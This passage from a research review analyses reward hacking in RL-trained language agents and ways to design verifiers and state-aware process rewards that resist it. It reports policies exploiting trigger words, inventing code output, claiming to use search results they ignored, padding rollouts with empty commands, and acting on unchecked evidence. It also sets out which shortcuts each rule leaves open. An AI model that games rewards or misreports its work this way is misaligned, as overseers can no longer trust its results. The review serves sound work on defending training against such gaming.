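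Inverting single rollouts changes their order within the group, and it reduced performance more than inverting whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the policy finished at 0.863 with single rollouts inverted, 0.883 with whole groups inverted, and 0.884 without errors. The noise in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment is closer to single-rollout inversion, since it alters each rollout separately and affects 80% of them at the 15% setting. The larger drop in their experiment therefore does not contradict the tolerance for inverted groups.

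Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30B judge, the policy peaked at 0.871. With a 4B judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but the 4B result looks much more like reward hacking than noise. Despite the paper's title, they do not claim robustness to persistent biases. They redraw their controlled errors each time a problem comes up, so the policy has no consistent error to exploit.

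### Systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between random and systematic errors. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct, while that of a systematic error also depends on another feature of the question or response, such as a word or a format. The policy may therefore learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors.

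They trained policies on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer, and built one kind of error into each verifier. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
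| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic rejections mostly delay learning. That fits Qwen better than OLMo, which was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. A policy can often learn to avoid systematic rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused language-detection errors.

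Systematic acceptance did much more harm, but how much depended on the trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy put the word before a mostly correct calculation. Once nearly every response contained it, the rewards were all the same and learning stalled. With "python", the policy began writing code it could not run and inventing the output, so training reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers.

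To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They calculate each response's advantage from the true reward, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means those responses are better than average. They trained a separate policy on each of 51 three-token triggers, and these four show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
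|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A trigger phrase is most dangerous when it is common and tends to appear in bad responses. Rewarding "reason step by" taught the policy to repeat the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" appeared in equally bad responses but was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the problems before it learned to use the phrase. Triggers that tend to appear in good responses become more common as those responses do, then stall learning once they appear in every response.

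The overall error rate poorly predicts these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepts nearly correct answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the true value. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but training on it went worse, probably because it consistently pushed the policy toward overestimates or underestimates. The trigger's reliability also matters, since the policy stopped exploiting "python" when it earned a false pass only half the time.

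Using a correct verifier every tenth step was enough to rescue runs where learning had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and combined it with correct work.

### When the findings agree

The three experiments are compatible if what matters is how each error affects comparisons within a group. With random errors, better rollouts still score higher on average, so training usually improves the policy, though more slowly and sometimes to a lower final performance. Systematic errors can be harmless if they rarely change the order of the rollouts, as with the missing-rule verifier. They do damage when they give higher scores to a worse kind of response that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce.

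Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and similarly concluded that the structure of verifier errors mattered more than their rate. The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

A verifier can also inflate rewards without the policy learning to exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5B policy on Python problems with their original tests, about three per problem, and again with about a hundred other tests per problem. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the extra passes went to programs that were actually wrong. But the two policies differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 400 steps.

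The wrong programs varied from problem to problem, and untrained models already wrote them, so there may have been no general habit, like padding or using the word "Certainly", for training to reinforce. A larger policy or a longer run might still find one. For now, the title *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* is too broad. The evidence better fits Arunkumar and colleagues' own more careful wording, that policies exploit optimism about behavior they can reach.

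They present their audit as an answer to Egashira and colleagues, who found that error rates could not predict the outcome of training, but the answer is only partial. The audit could detect the weakness of the sufficiency check because the audited texts included explanations that cite every feature, the exploit the policy later found. The "python" verifier would look nearly perfect in an audit unless someone had thought to include responses with that word. Selection error measures how badly a verifier handles exploits its designers anticipate, but the policy may find others.

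### Learning only from rejections

If a verifier's acceptances are the main danger, a training method can ignore them. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) considers checks that are much more reliable when they reject work than when they accept it. For example, a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may also be wrong. Depending on the benchmark, 21% to 65% of a 4B model's programs that passed the public tests were wrong.

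Their method, NOPO, makes rejected responses less likely and never directly reinforces accepted ones. The penalty weakens once a response has become less likely than it was under the original model. NOPO also multiplies each update by the share of rollouts in the group that passed. If two of eight rollouts pass, the six rejected ones count at a quarter of full strength. If none pass, the group has no effect, because the policy has produced no better alternative to move toward.

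On five benchmarks of code, logic and mathematics, the 4B policy solved an average of 52.9% of problems within 16 attempts after training with NOPO, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. The 8B policy reached 52.1% with NOPO and 48.3% with GRPO. More varied attempts can raise these percentages, so they do not show that a single attempt became more reliable.

Xu and colleagues' approach would probably slow the growth of an exploit more than prevent it. When training makes rejected responses less likely, some of their probability moves to accepted responses that are wrong. If a check accepts every padded explanation, the explanations that become less likely would be the honest but incomplete ones.

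## Rules that tie credit to the state of the work

A research agent that earns credit for searching can run the searches and ignore the results. Each search is genuine, so it passes a rule that checks only the call. A state-aware rule also checks what the agent has done, found or changed so far. The same command can then earn credit at one point in the work and a penalty at another.

### Searching without using the results

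*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut called tool-call hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards for well-formed tool calls and correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. The paper studies deep research agents, which answer questions by searching several sources in turn. These agents usually train on a weighted sum of a format score and an answer score, so a model that already knows the answer can earn both scores without reading any of the sources.

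Tool-call hacking has two signs. The agent's calls narrow to one tool or a fixed pattern, and its reasoning and answers stay the same when someone alters the search results in ways that should matter.

Ma and colleagues found the collapse when they retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the tool that opens web pages. This is weak evidence of hacking by itself, because one tool may be enough to answer the questions. The retrained agent averaged 60.2% on seven sets of questions, slightly below the original's 61.8%, so it gained nothing from the extra tools.

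When the text of a search result was replaced with the single word "content" to test the agent's reasoning, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next check. This is direct evidence of the problem, but it is only one step, and no frequency is reported. An unchanged answer is not always a sign of hacking, since a search may confirm the answer the agent already had. *ToolGate* (2026), a filter for agents that answer questions about images, cut tool calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question, mainly by removing calls that would have left the agent's immediate answer unchanged.

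### Proof-of-Use

Proof-of-Use gives every search result an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the ones it will use. Training combines three rewards.

The citation reward is +1 for a step that meets three conditions and −1 otherwise:

- The statement follows the required format.
- The verdict matches the citations, so "helpful" comes with at least one identifier and "not helpful" with none.
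- Every cited identifier appears in the results the tool has just returned.

The rollout's score is the average over its steps, or zero if the agent answers without using a tool.

The last condition makes the rule state-aware, because an identifier that is valid after one search may be invalid after the next. But an agent can still earn +1 at each step without reading anything, by citing the top result every time or calling every result unhelpful. *DR Tulu* (2025), another training method for research agents, therefore scores citations in two ways. The first score is the share of cited identifiers that exist, and the second comes from a language-model judge that checks whether the cited text supports the claim. A report that cites a real but irrelevant source for every claim gets full marks on the first score and zero on the second.

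Proof-of-Use's second reward tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. The training code picks one correctly cited step and alters its results. If the agent called them helpful, the code replaces the cited text with unrelated snippets. If the agent called them unhelpful, the code replaces one result with an invented passage that is relevant to the question. Let q be the probability the agent gave to "helpful" before the change and q′ the probability after it. The reward is q − q′ in the first case and q′ − q in the second. In the first case, an agent whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7, while one whose probability stays the same earns 0.

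This reduces the reward for citing by rote, but it tests only the verdict. An agent could learn to recognize whether a text is on topic and still answer from memory. The invented passages need not be true, so the reward also encourages the agent to judge fabricated text helpful. Relying on a tool can do harm when the tool is wrong. *ToolGate* includes 309 calls in which the tool returned a wrong result and the agent would have answered correctly without it. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them.

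The third reward scores the answer. A judge estimates how well the cited evidence supports the answer, and another score compares the answer with the known one. The reward is

R_answer = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness,

where the weight α depends on the policy's recent average correctness, c:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c))).

The two scores count equally when c reaches the threshold τ, and κ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. With illustrative values of τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, α is 0.88 when the policy averages 0.3 and 0.12 when it averages 0.7. Training therefore first rewards answers that follow from the evidence, even if they are wrong, and then shifts toward rewarding correct answers.

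The total is the average of the three rewards, or −1 if the rollout breaks the basic format. The table shows this calculation for some invented rollouts late in training, when α is close to zero.

| Rollout | Citation | Sensitivity | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the results, right answer | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Cites by rote, right answer from memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Uses the results, wrong answer | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.57 |
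| No search, right answer from memory | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Cites by rote, wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

An agent gets the highest reward by using the evidence, but one that already knows the answer can still double its reward by adding a search and ignoring the results. Early in training, the support score makes this less rewarding, because an answer from memory may not match the cited text.

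Ma and colleagues trained a 7B policy on two sets of multi-step research questions and tested it on seven sets. Their listed scores from a language-model judge average 67.4% for Proof-of-Use and 60.2% for the DeepResearcher agent with the same tools. The lead falls from 7.2 points to 4.6 when answers are scored by word overlap with the reference answer. The smaller figure is the safer guide because Proof-of-Use was trained on a judge's scores. Some of the lead may also come from the GPT-5 demonstrations that Proof-of-Use started from, though a policy trained only on them averaged 41.9%.

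A test that added a deliberately irrelevant tool gives more direct evidence about tool use. On a set of biomedical questions, the added tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, but lowered Proof-of-Use's only from 45.6 to 43.9.

In the ablations, removing the support score made training unstable, with frequent collapses. A fixed mix of support and correctness slowed learning and lowered the final score. Testing two altered steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score. These comparisons suggest that the rewards improve accuracy, but they do not measure how often the trained agent's answer changes when its evidence does, which the definition of tool-call hacking depends on.

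### Credit for the first useful call

A simpler way to encourage tool use is to assign a fixed reward to each kind of call. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a first attempt that gave 1.0 for a call matching the reference solution, 0.3 for other look-ups and 0.1 for other changes to the database. It subtracted 0.2 for exact duplicates, but a new look-up earned credit whether or not the task needed it. The resulting policy passed 54% of tasks on a customer-service benchmark, compared with 68% for a policy trained on outcomes alone.

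*Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards agents for finding evidence. The agents answer questions about images by cropping the image, searching for similar images or searching for text. Each training question comes with a Necessary Tool-Evidence Path, which lists the evidence needed to answer it. Each entry gives a goal, the tool expected to reach it and the fact the agent should extract. A stronger model writes these lists from the policy's earlier attempts, keeping the useful steps from successful attempts and filling in the missing steps for failed ones.

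During training, a judge decides whether each call aims at a goal on the list and whether the agent's next piece of reasoning contains the required fact. For a list of N goals, the process reward is

R = (0.7F + 0.3G − 0.3M − 0.1D) / N.

F is the number of facts extracted, G the number of goals targeted at least once, M the number of calls that match no goal, and D the number of repeat calls toward a goal. During training, half of this reward is added to the scores for format and the final answer.

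Because G counts goals and not calls, only the first call toward a goal earns the 0.3. One test question asks when the game Stray comes out on the Nintendo Switch. The fully trained agent found the date in one search and stopped, which is worth 1 under the formula. An agent trained only to target the right goals also found the date in its first search, but then ran eight more searches for it. Those repeats would reduce its score to 0.2. If every call toward the goal earned 0.3, they would have added 2.4 instead. (The appendix describes stricter accounting, in which a goal leaves the list once the agent has the fact. Each later search then counts as a miss, and the score would be −1.4.)

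The repeat penalty is small enough that honest retries can still be worthwhile. If the first search failed, another one incurs the 0.1 penalty and earns 0.7 if it succeeds, so retrying raises the expected reward when the chance of success is above one in seven.

Repeated calls earned no goal credit, but without the penalty their share of all calls still rose from 4.9% before training to 13.5% after. With the penalty, it fell to 1.0%. Long and colleagues measured these shares by having a judge label the calls in 300 rollouts from each model, and human reviewers agreed with the judge in 97 of 100 cases.

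The final method used about half as many calls as a policy trained on answers alone, with nearly the same accuracy. Across seven benchmarks, it averaged 69.7% with 1.55 calls per question, while the answer-only policy averaged 69.6% with 3.11. The comparison is rough because the answer-only policy had a smaller training set. Rewarding only well-aimed calls worked much worse, with accuracy on search questions ending at 34.6%, compared with 59.4% for the full method. During that run, the process reward rose to about 1.6 while the answer reward collapsed. The run lacked both the credit for extracting facts and the penalty for repeats, so the result does not show which matters more.

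First-time credit depends on the quality of the list of goals. An agent loses reward if it confirms a date with a second source or finds a valid route that the stronger model did not foresee. In the larger of the two training sets, 38% of the lists came from failed attempts, so the stronger model had to infer what a successful attempt would have needed.

### Evidence about the right item

The order of steps matters more when an agent can issue refunds or change records. An outcome verifier may accept a correct final record even though the agent never checked whether the change was allowed. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts these near misses in retail customer-service tasks that agents completed successfully. It found that 34.7% of the changes still lacked a required earlier look-up when agents used its own system for guiding them through company rules. The figure was 47.3% with a comparable system,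 *PolicyGuard* (2026).

A precondition blocks or fails an action unless certain facts hold first. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) enforces preconditions with coded gates that read the database just before a change. A gate can check, for example, whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation or whether the agent has read a record before writing to it.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, add that the evidence must concern the same item the agent acts on. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge, C2. The agent looks up a different charge, C1, sees an amount of $49.99 and refunds $49.99 for C2. The refund may be correct and go through, but the agent has verified nothing about C2. A rule that requires only some look-up before a refund would accept this refund.

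The SafeActBench benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service and healthcare. A program keeps an evidence ledger, which records each fact with the item it describes and the call that produced it. An action counts as supported only if the ledger already held every required fact about that item. In longer tasks, later actions must also use what earlier ones returned. For example, a message to the customer must contain the number of the refund the agent actually made.

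Lin and colleagues tested the program by replacing valid evidence with evidence about the wrong item or from an outdated state. It rejected all 20 wrong-item cases and all 30 outdated ones. It had also rejected four valid alternatives because of a date-handling fault, which the researchers fixed before the main evaluation. Human reviewers then checked its verdicts on 300 actions and disagreed with five.

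The main evaluation covered five models, each run with two agent programs. In tasks that called for one action, the agents acted before completing the required investigation in 37% to 67% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and program. When they completed the investigation first, they succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten setups.

Lin and colleagues also tested how agents respond to missing evidence by removing one decisive record from each of 43 cases and rerunning three of the setups. The agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have returned the record, so a rule that only required the call could have passed nearly all of them. The evidence did have some influence, since removing the record made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act.

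Preconditions create a new shortcut, since an agent can avoid violating them by never acting. SafeActBench therefore includes cases where the right decision is not to act, but the agent passes only if it first completes the investigation that shows why. Agents stopped too soon in 22% to 63% of these cases.

The facts must also come from outside the agent's own statements. In an example from *PolicyGuard*, an agent stated that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare increase, and the verifier accepted this without checking. The booking system then rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low. The ledger admits only the task description and tool outputs.

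SafeActBench is an evaluation, and Lin and colleagues did not train a policy against it. Current agents often fail the evidence test, but the results don't show how reliable the ledger would remain if a policy learned from its verdicts.

### Stages, penalties and caps

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses several kinds of state-aware rule to train coding agents. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan. Another language model translates the plan into stages with entry and exit conditions, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A bug fix might have stages for finding the fault, reproducing it, changing the code and testing the change. After the rollout, a model assigns each step to a stage. A stage earns +1 if its exit conditions hold at the end and −1 otherwise.

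Code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and a judge handles the others, such as whether a change addresses the cause of a bug. Lean therefore guarantees that the verdicts combine correctly, but not that each verdict is right. Wang and colleagues had Claude review 1,200 rollouts, and it found errors in 4.8% of the stage verdicts. Most of the errors came from rollouts too long for the judge to read in full. As with other verifiers, the error rate does not show whether a policy can learn to cause the errors.

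One such exploit is easy to imagine. If a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, an agent can run the same test several times without changing anything, and the judge may count each run as an attempt. Six coded rules guard against this kind of padding. Two of them depend on what the agent has already done. They penalize the third identical command in a row, and a repeated command within a stage when the agent has changed nothing. The other four catch empty steps:

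- commands that do nothing or only wait
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the last one that take no action.

These rules can only subtract reward, so a policy cannot earn anything by satisfying them. *HIPIF* (2026), a training method for agents on long tasks, likewise penalizes an action when the agent repeats it under the same subgoal and gets the same result. Under such a rule, the agent could lose reward for counting missing values a second time in the unchanged file from *MLToolBench*. It would not lose reward for rerunning a test after a successful fix, because the result would be different.

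Wang and colleagues combine the three levels in one formula. The outcome α is 1 if the rollout solves the task and −1 if it fails, and β is the stage reward. A step normally earns

r = α + wβ,

where w is 0.5 for a solved task and 0.2 for a failed one. If a step breaks one of the six rules, it earns r or −1, whichever is lower.

| Task and stage | Normal step | Penalized step |
|---|---|---|
| Solved task, verified stage | 1.5 | −1.0 |
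| Solved task, failed stage | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Failed task, verified stage | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Failed task, failed stage | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The weights cap the stage reward well below the outcome reward, so a step in a failed rollout receives at most −0.8 however many stages the rollout completes. This is less than any normal step in a successful rollout receives. An empty command in a successful rollout receives −1 instead of 1.5, so the penalty is large where the agent has most to gain from padding. The penalty does not change the reward in a failed stage of a failed task.

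Training uses this formula only when none of the rollouts in a group succeed or at least 75% do. In all other groups, every step earns the outcome reward, because the mix of successes and failures already gives the policy something to learn from. In the main runs, which use 32 rollouts per group, these are the groups with 1 to 23 successes. The six penalties do not apply in these groups, so an empty command in a successful rollout gets full credit.

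The cap also has less effect than it appears to when every rollout fails. The method calculates advantages by comparing steps from the same stage across the group, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the small weight. Suppose half the steps earn −0.8 and half earn −1.2. The average is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as they would be with a larger weight. The stage verdicts, some of which come from the judge, then determine the direction of training.

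A penalized step can even receive a reward above the average for such a group. If three quarters of the steps receive −1.2 and one quarter receive −0.8, the average is −1.1. An empty command in a verified stage receives −1, so training makes it slightly more likely. A penalty large enough to put the step below every normal one would avoid this.

The penalties still made a clear difference when Wang and colleagues trained a 9B policy for 30 steps with and without them, then tested both versions on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

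| Policy | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% |
| Trained without penalties | 49.4% |
| Trained with penalties | 56.0% |

Without the penalties, the policy produced 66.8% more of the penalized repetitions than the base model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the policy trained with the full method. It filled its rollouts with printed messages and repeated read-only commands. Training with the stage rewards still helped it solve more issues than before, but it achieved less than half of the potential gain.

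With the penalties, the policy showed almost none of these behaviors. This result is less informative than the benchmark score, because training directly penalized whatever the six rules detect, and the policy may have padded in ways they do not cover. The benchmark score comes from repository tests, which do not depend on those rules.

Longer training raised the 9B policy's score to 64.2%. A 27B model that already solved 83.0% of the issues improved only to 84.2%, but its score on TerminalBench-2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 69.6% to 77.3%.

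One of those command-line tasks shows how an exit condition can miss an error. The agent had to write text-replacement rules that produce every legal move in a chess position. Two thirds of the way through training, the 27B policy passed five of its six stages, including the final verification, but only two of the task's four tests. Its rules allowed a king to castle out of check, which is illegal. The plan required only that the squares between the king and rook be empty and that the right to castle remain, so the agent's work met the exit conditions derived from that plan.

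Since the agent writes the plan, it might learn to write plans that are easy to satisfy. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by training the planning text on the task outcome alone, so a vague plan earns no direct credit for the stages it makes easier to pass.

### Which shortcut each rule blocks

The missing-values rule introduced earlier gave credit whenever an agent ran the counting command. The table shows how each form of rule could change it and how an agent could still exploit the changed version.

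| Form | Possible rule | Shortcut blocked | Shortcut left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Allow model fitting only after a count on the current version of the same file | Acting on no evidence, old evidence or evidence about another file | Counting and ignoring the result |
| First-time credit | Pay for one count per version of the file | Repeating a rewarded action | Making trivial edits to create new versions |
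| Penalty only | Subtract reward for counting again when nothing has changed | Filling a rollout with repeated or empty steps | Padding in a form the rule does not describe |
| Cap below the outcome reward | Keep all credit for method smaller than the reward for a good model | Collecting process credit instead of solving the task | Padding among rollouts with the same outcome |

Some validators also apply different preconditions in different phases of the work. The trivial edits exploit the reward in the same way as the simulated cyclist that rode in circles to be rewarded repeatedly for moving toward its goal. Potential-based shaping would cancel the reward for these edits by deducting credit whenever the agent undoes its progress.

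None of the rules in the table requires the agent to use what it found. A designer could require the agent to fill or drop the values the count revealed, but this works only where a program can recognize the right response. Altering the evidence is a more general test for research questions, where many responses are reasonable. It also takes more computation, since the training code has to change the results and run part of the policy again. That may be why Proof-of-Use normally tests only one step per rollout.

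Designers also have to decide whether process credit should ever outweigh the outcome. Under the cap in *Lean4AgenticRL*, a normal step in a successful rollout always earns more than one in a failed rollout, even if the success was a lucky guess. Proof-of-Use has no such cap. In the invented rollouts above, a wrong answer based on evidence earned 0.57 and a right answer from memory without a search earned 0.33. The cap suits coding tasks with thorough tests, because a program that passes is probably correct however the agent arrived at it. Proof-of-Use's ordering makes more sense for a research report whose readers need to trace each claim to a source, but it lets a policy gain more reward by fooling the process checks.

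## Validators of method in data science and research

In data science, a faulty method can raise the outcome score, so a strict check of the result may reward the fault. The usual cause is leakage, where a model learns from information that will not be available when the model is in use. Suppose a hospital wants to predict at admission which patients will die during their stay. Its past records include each patient's length of stay, which nobody knows at admission. A model that uses length of stay will look much more accurate than it can be in practice.

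In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents this task with synthetic hospital records and asked them only to maximize AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Agents running on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used leaking columns in all ten runs. When the instructions also ruled out information from after admission, neither agent used them in any of ten runs. Without that instruction, using the columns broke no rule, and the objective favored it. A simple procedure with no language model, which repeatedly adds whichever column most improves the score, chose the same columns every time.

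The inflation from leakage can be hard to see. On 430,731 real hospital admissions, leakage raised AUROC by only 0.07, but it raised AUPRC by 0.38, a measure that is more sensitive when the outcome is rare.

To guard against inflated scores, analysts normally fit models on training data, compare them on validation data and set test data aside for a final measurement. The winner's validation score tends to be slightly too high, because the best of many candidates is often partly lucky. Scoring the winner once on hidden test data avoids this problem, but it does not expose every leak. Length of stay predicts death in the test records just as well as in the training records, so a model that relies on it would pass the hidden test too, and finding the fault requires checking the method.

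### One episode in GRACE-DS

GRACE-DS, the test environment used in the missing-values example, combines method checks with a hidden test. The agent receives training rows with answers and validation rows without them, and it never sees the test rows. Every action belongs to one of eight states.

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Plan | The agent names its metric, validation strategy and main risks |
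| Explore | The agent inspects the data without changing it |
| Engineer features | The agent defines preprocessing that can run again on new data |
| Model | The agent fits a candidate model and registers it |
| Code | The agent runs other calculations |
| Fix code | The agent repairs a failure |
| Validate | The environment scores the candidate on validation data |
| Submit | The environment scores one candidate on the hidden test |

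Each state has its own limits on steps, time and repeats, so an agent cannot spend a whole episode exploring.

In an episode released by Tsymbalov and colleagues, the agent had to predict which customers would leave a bank. It planned to fit a simple random forest, explore the data and then try logistic regression. The environment returned a hint that the plan did not specify an evaluation metric.

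Such hints come from a checklist that the environment compiles for each dataset. The checklist includes an item on duplicates, for example, only if the data contain duplicates. The checks also depend on the current stage, so the environment does not check for a fitted model while the agent is still planning. For each unresolved item, the agent learns what kind of problem remains but not how the environment detects it.

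The agent's third candidate scored 0.8943 on validation data, below its earlier best of 0.9425. The environment flagged the drop, and the agent switched to gradient boosting, which reached 0.9506. The environment then marked two concerns as resolved, because the candidates now covered different types of model and the latest one had beaten the previous best score.

If an action fails, the environment restores the workspace to its earlier state, shows the error and suggests a direction for repair. It also keeps protected copies of the original data and compares their hashes (digital fingerprints) to detect tampering. When the agent stops, the environment selects the candidate with the best validation score, runs it again in a fresh workspace and scores it once on the hidden test.

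Most of this protection does not depend on secrecy. The agent cannot train on test answers that it never receives, even if it knows the rules. The checklist does depend on secrecy, because its validators search for text patterns and an agent that knew the patterns could write code to match them.

Hiding the patterns makes this harder, but the agent still sees its reward after each step. A prompted agent has only about eight model calls in which to work out what raises the reward. A policy in training would have thousands of rollouts, so it could learn what the patterns accept without ever seeing them. (Tsymbalov and colleagues have also published their code, so a future model may have read the patterns.)

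### How the reward is calculated

The reward starts from a weighted sum,

w = 0.55 × performance + 0.15 × plan + 0.30 × code.

Where reference scores exist, performance is 0 for a trivial baseline and 1 for a strong model with default settings. The plan score measures how much of the expected planning the agent covered. The code score averages the active checks on its code and on each stage of the work. The environment then subtracts penalties, up to 60% of w:

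reward = w − min(penalties, 0.6w).

Honest partial work receives a small minimum reward. Any of four critical errors sets the reward to zero: using the answer as an input, refitting on training and validation data together, accessing private data, or tampering with the protected copies.

These invented cases show how the parts combine.

| Work | Performance | Plan and code | Penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
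| Useless model, perfect checklist | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| The same with many minor faults | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Good model, no checklist credit | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Good model, perfect checklist | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| The same with a critical error | 0.8 | 1 | – | 0 |

The weights limit an agent with a useless model to 0.45, so it cannot match one that does well on both the model and the checks. But at that limit it still scores slightly higher than an agent that builds a good model and satisfies none of the checks. The stricter cap in *Lean4AgenticRL* prevents this reversal for normal steps.

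The limit on penalties leaves another gap. In the second case, penalties reach their maximum at 0.27, so further minor faults add no penalty.

Checklist credit is also easy to get. In the bank episode, the agent's reward was 0.4446, almost the full 0.45, after it wrote its plan but before it looked at the data or fitted a model. Across the seven main ways of running the agents, the code score averaged between 0.274 and 0.282 out of a possible 0.30. If the rollouts in a GRPO group scored as similarly, the code checks would do little to separate them.

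### Process reward and test quality

Tsymbalov and colleagues ran more than 7,000 episodes with eight language models on ten prediction tasks. The table compares five ways of running the agents, with 480 episodes each. The unstructured agent has the same workspace and validation feedback as the others but no named stages or hints. The restarting agent starts over up to eight times. The environment sets each stage under the fixed schedule, while the flexible agent chooses its own order.

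| Way of working | Process reward | Test quality | Test quality, scored episodes only | Valid completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.475 | 0.536 | 0.604 | 88.8% |
| Unstructured | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.762 | 69.2% |
| Restarts | 0.531 | 0.686 | 0.716 | 95.8% |
| Fixed schedule | 0.605 | 0.655 | 0.779 | 84.2% |
| Flexible stages | 0.600 | 0.754 | 0.779 | 96.9% |

The main measure of test quality counts an episode without a final score as zero. An episode is a valid completion only if it produces a reproducible model that receives its one test score without a rule violation or a rescue by the environment.

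The unstructured agent has the highest reward and the lowest test quality, which looks like reward hacking. Its low test quality comes mainly from the 138 episodes with a protocol violation. The reward formula does not list these violations among the critical errors, so an agent can keep its reward for work that never gets a test score. The unstructured agent's models did almost as well as the flexible agent's when they received a test score, and their validation scores were slightly higher (0.760 compared with 0.737).

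The unstructured agent's higher reward seems to come from smaller deductions. Before deductions, the average contributions from performance, plan and code add up to 0.901 for the unstructured agent and 0.912 for the flexible one. An agent without named stages probably faces fewer checks and so has fewer chances to lose reward. Similarly, removing the feature-engineering stage from the flexible agent raised its reward by 0.027, while test quality fell by 0.022, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Rewards are therefore hard to compare between agents that face different checks.

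The flexible agent beat single attempts on all ten tasks, but its average lead of 0.068 over restarts comes almost entirely from one physics task, where it led by 0.627. On the other nine tasks its lead averaged 0.006, and restarts did better on six of them.

Restarts produced critical errors in 34 episodes, compared with one for the flexible agent. Tsymbalov and colleagues attribute this to the lack of corrective feedback between attempts, but eight fresh attempts also give an agent eight chances to make an error. Single attempts had a critical error in 0.8% of episodes. At that rate, eight independent attempts would include at least one error 6.5% of the time, close to the 7.1% observed for restarts. The unstructured agent also received no hints about method, yet it had critical errors in only five episodes. Continuing from existing code may therefore prevent more critical errors than the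 hints do.

The named stages are somewhat useful in themselves. Removing the exploration stage lowered the flexible agent's test quality by 0.084, partly because fewer episodes ended validly. These agents apparently use some of what they find in the data, unlike AIDE, which mostly ignored the analysis Au and colleagues gave it.

### Does the reward track quality?

To see whether the reward could guide an agent, Tsymbalov and colleagues calculated its rank correlation with test quality separately for each task. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reward ranks episodes exactly by quality, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation averaged 0.296 and was positive on nine of the ten tasks.

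Most of this weak correlation comes from the performance score. Recalculating the reward from before the final test with different weights gave correlations of 0.239 for performance alone, 0.176 for the standard mixture, and 0.050 for the code checks alone, with an interval for the code checks that includes zero.

A method check can be useful even if it does not predict test scores, because some of the faults it looks for do not lower those scores. The evidence for such a check has to come from another source, such as experts who review the work it flags. However, a low correlation between the code checks and test scores does mean that the checks would be a poor substitute for the hidden test.

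### Telling agents to pursue the reward

Tsymbalov and colleagues also changed the flexible agent's instructions to see whether it would game the reward. The last row of the table shows a red team, or deliberate attacker, that had to treat the reward as its only goal and avoid solving the task.

| Instruction | Change in reward | Change in test quality |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the reward, checklist hidden | +0.003 | −0.050 |
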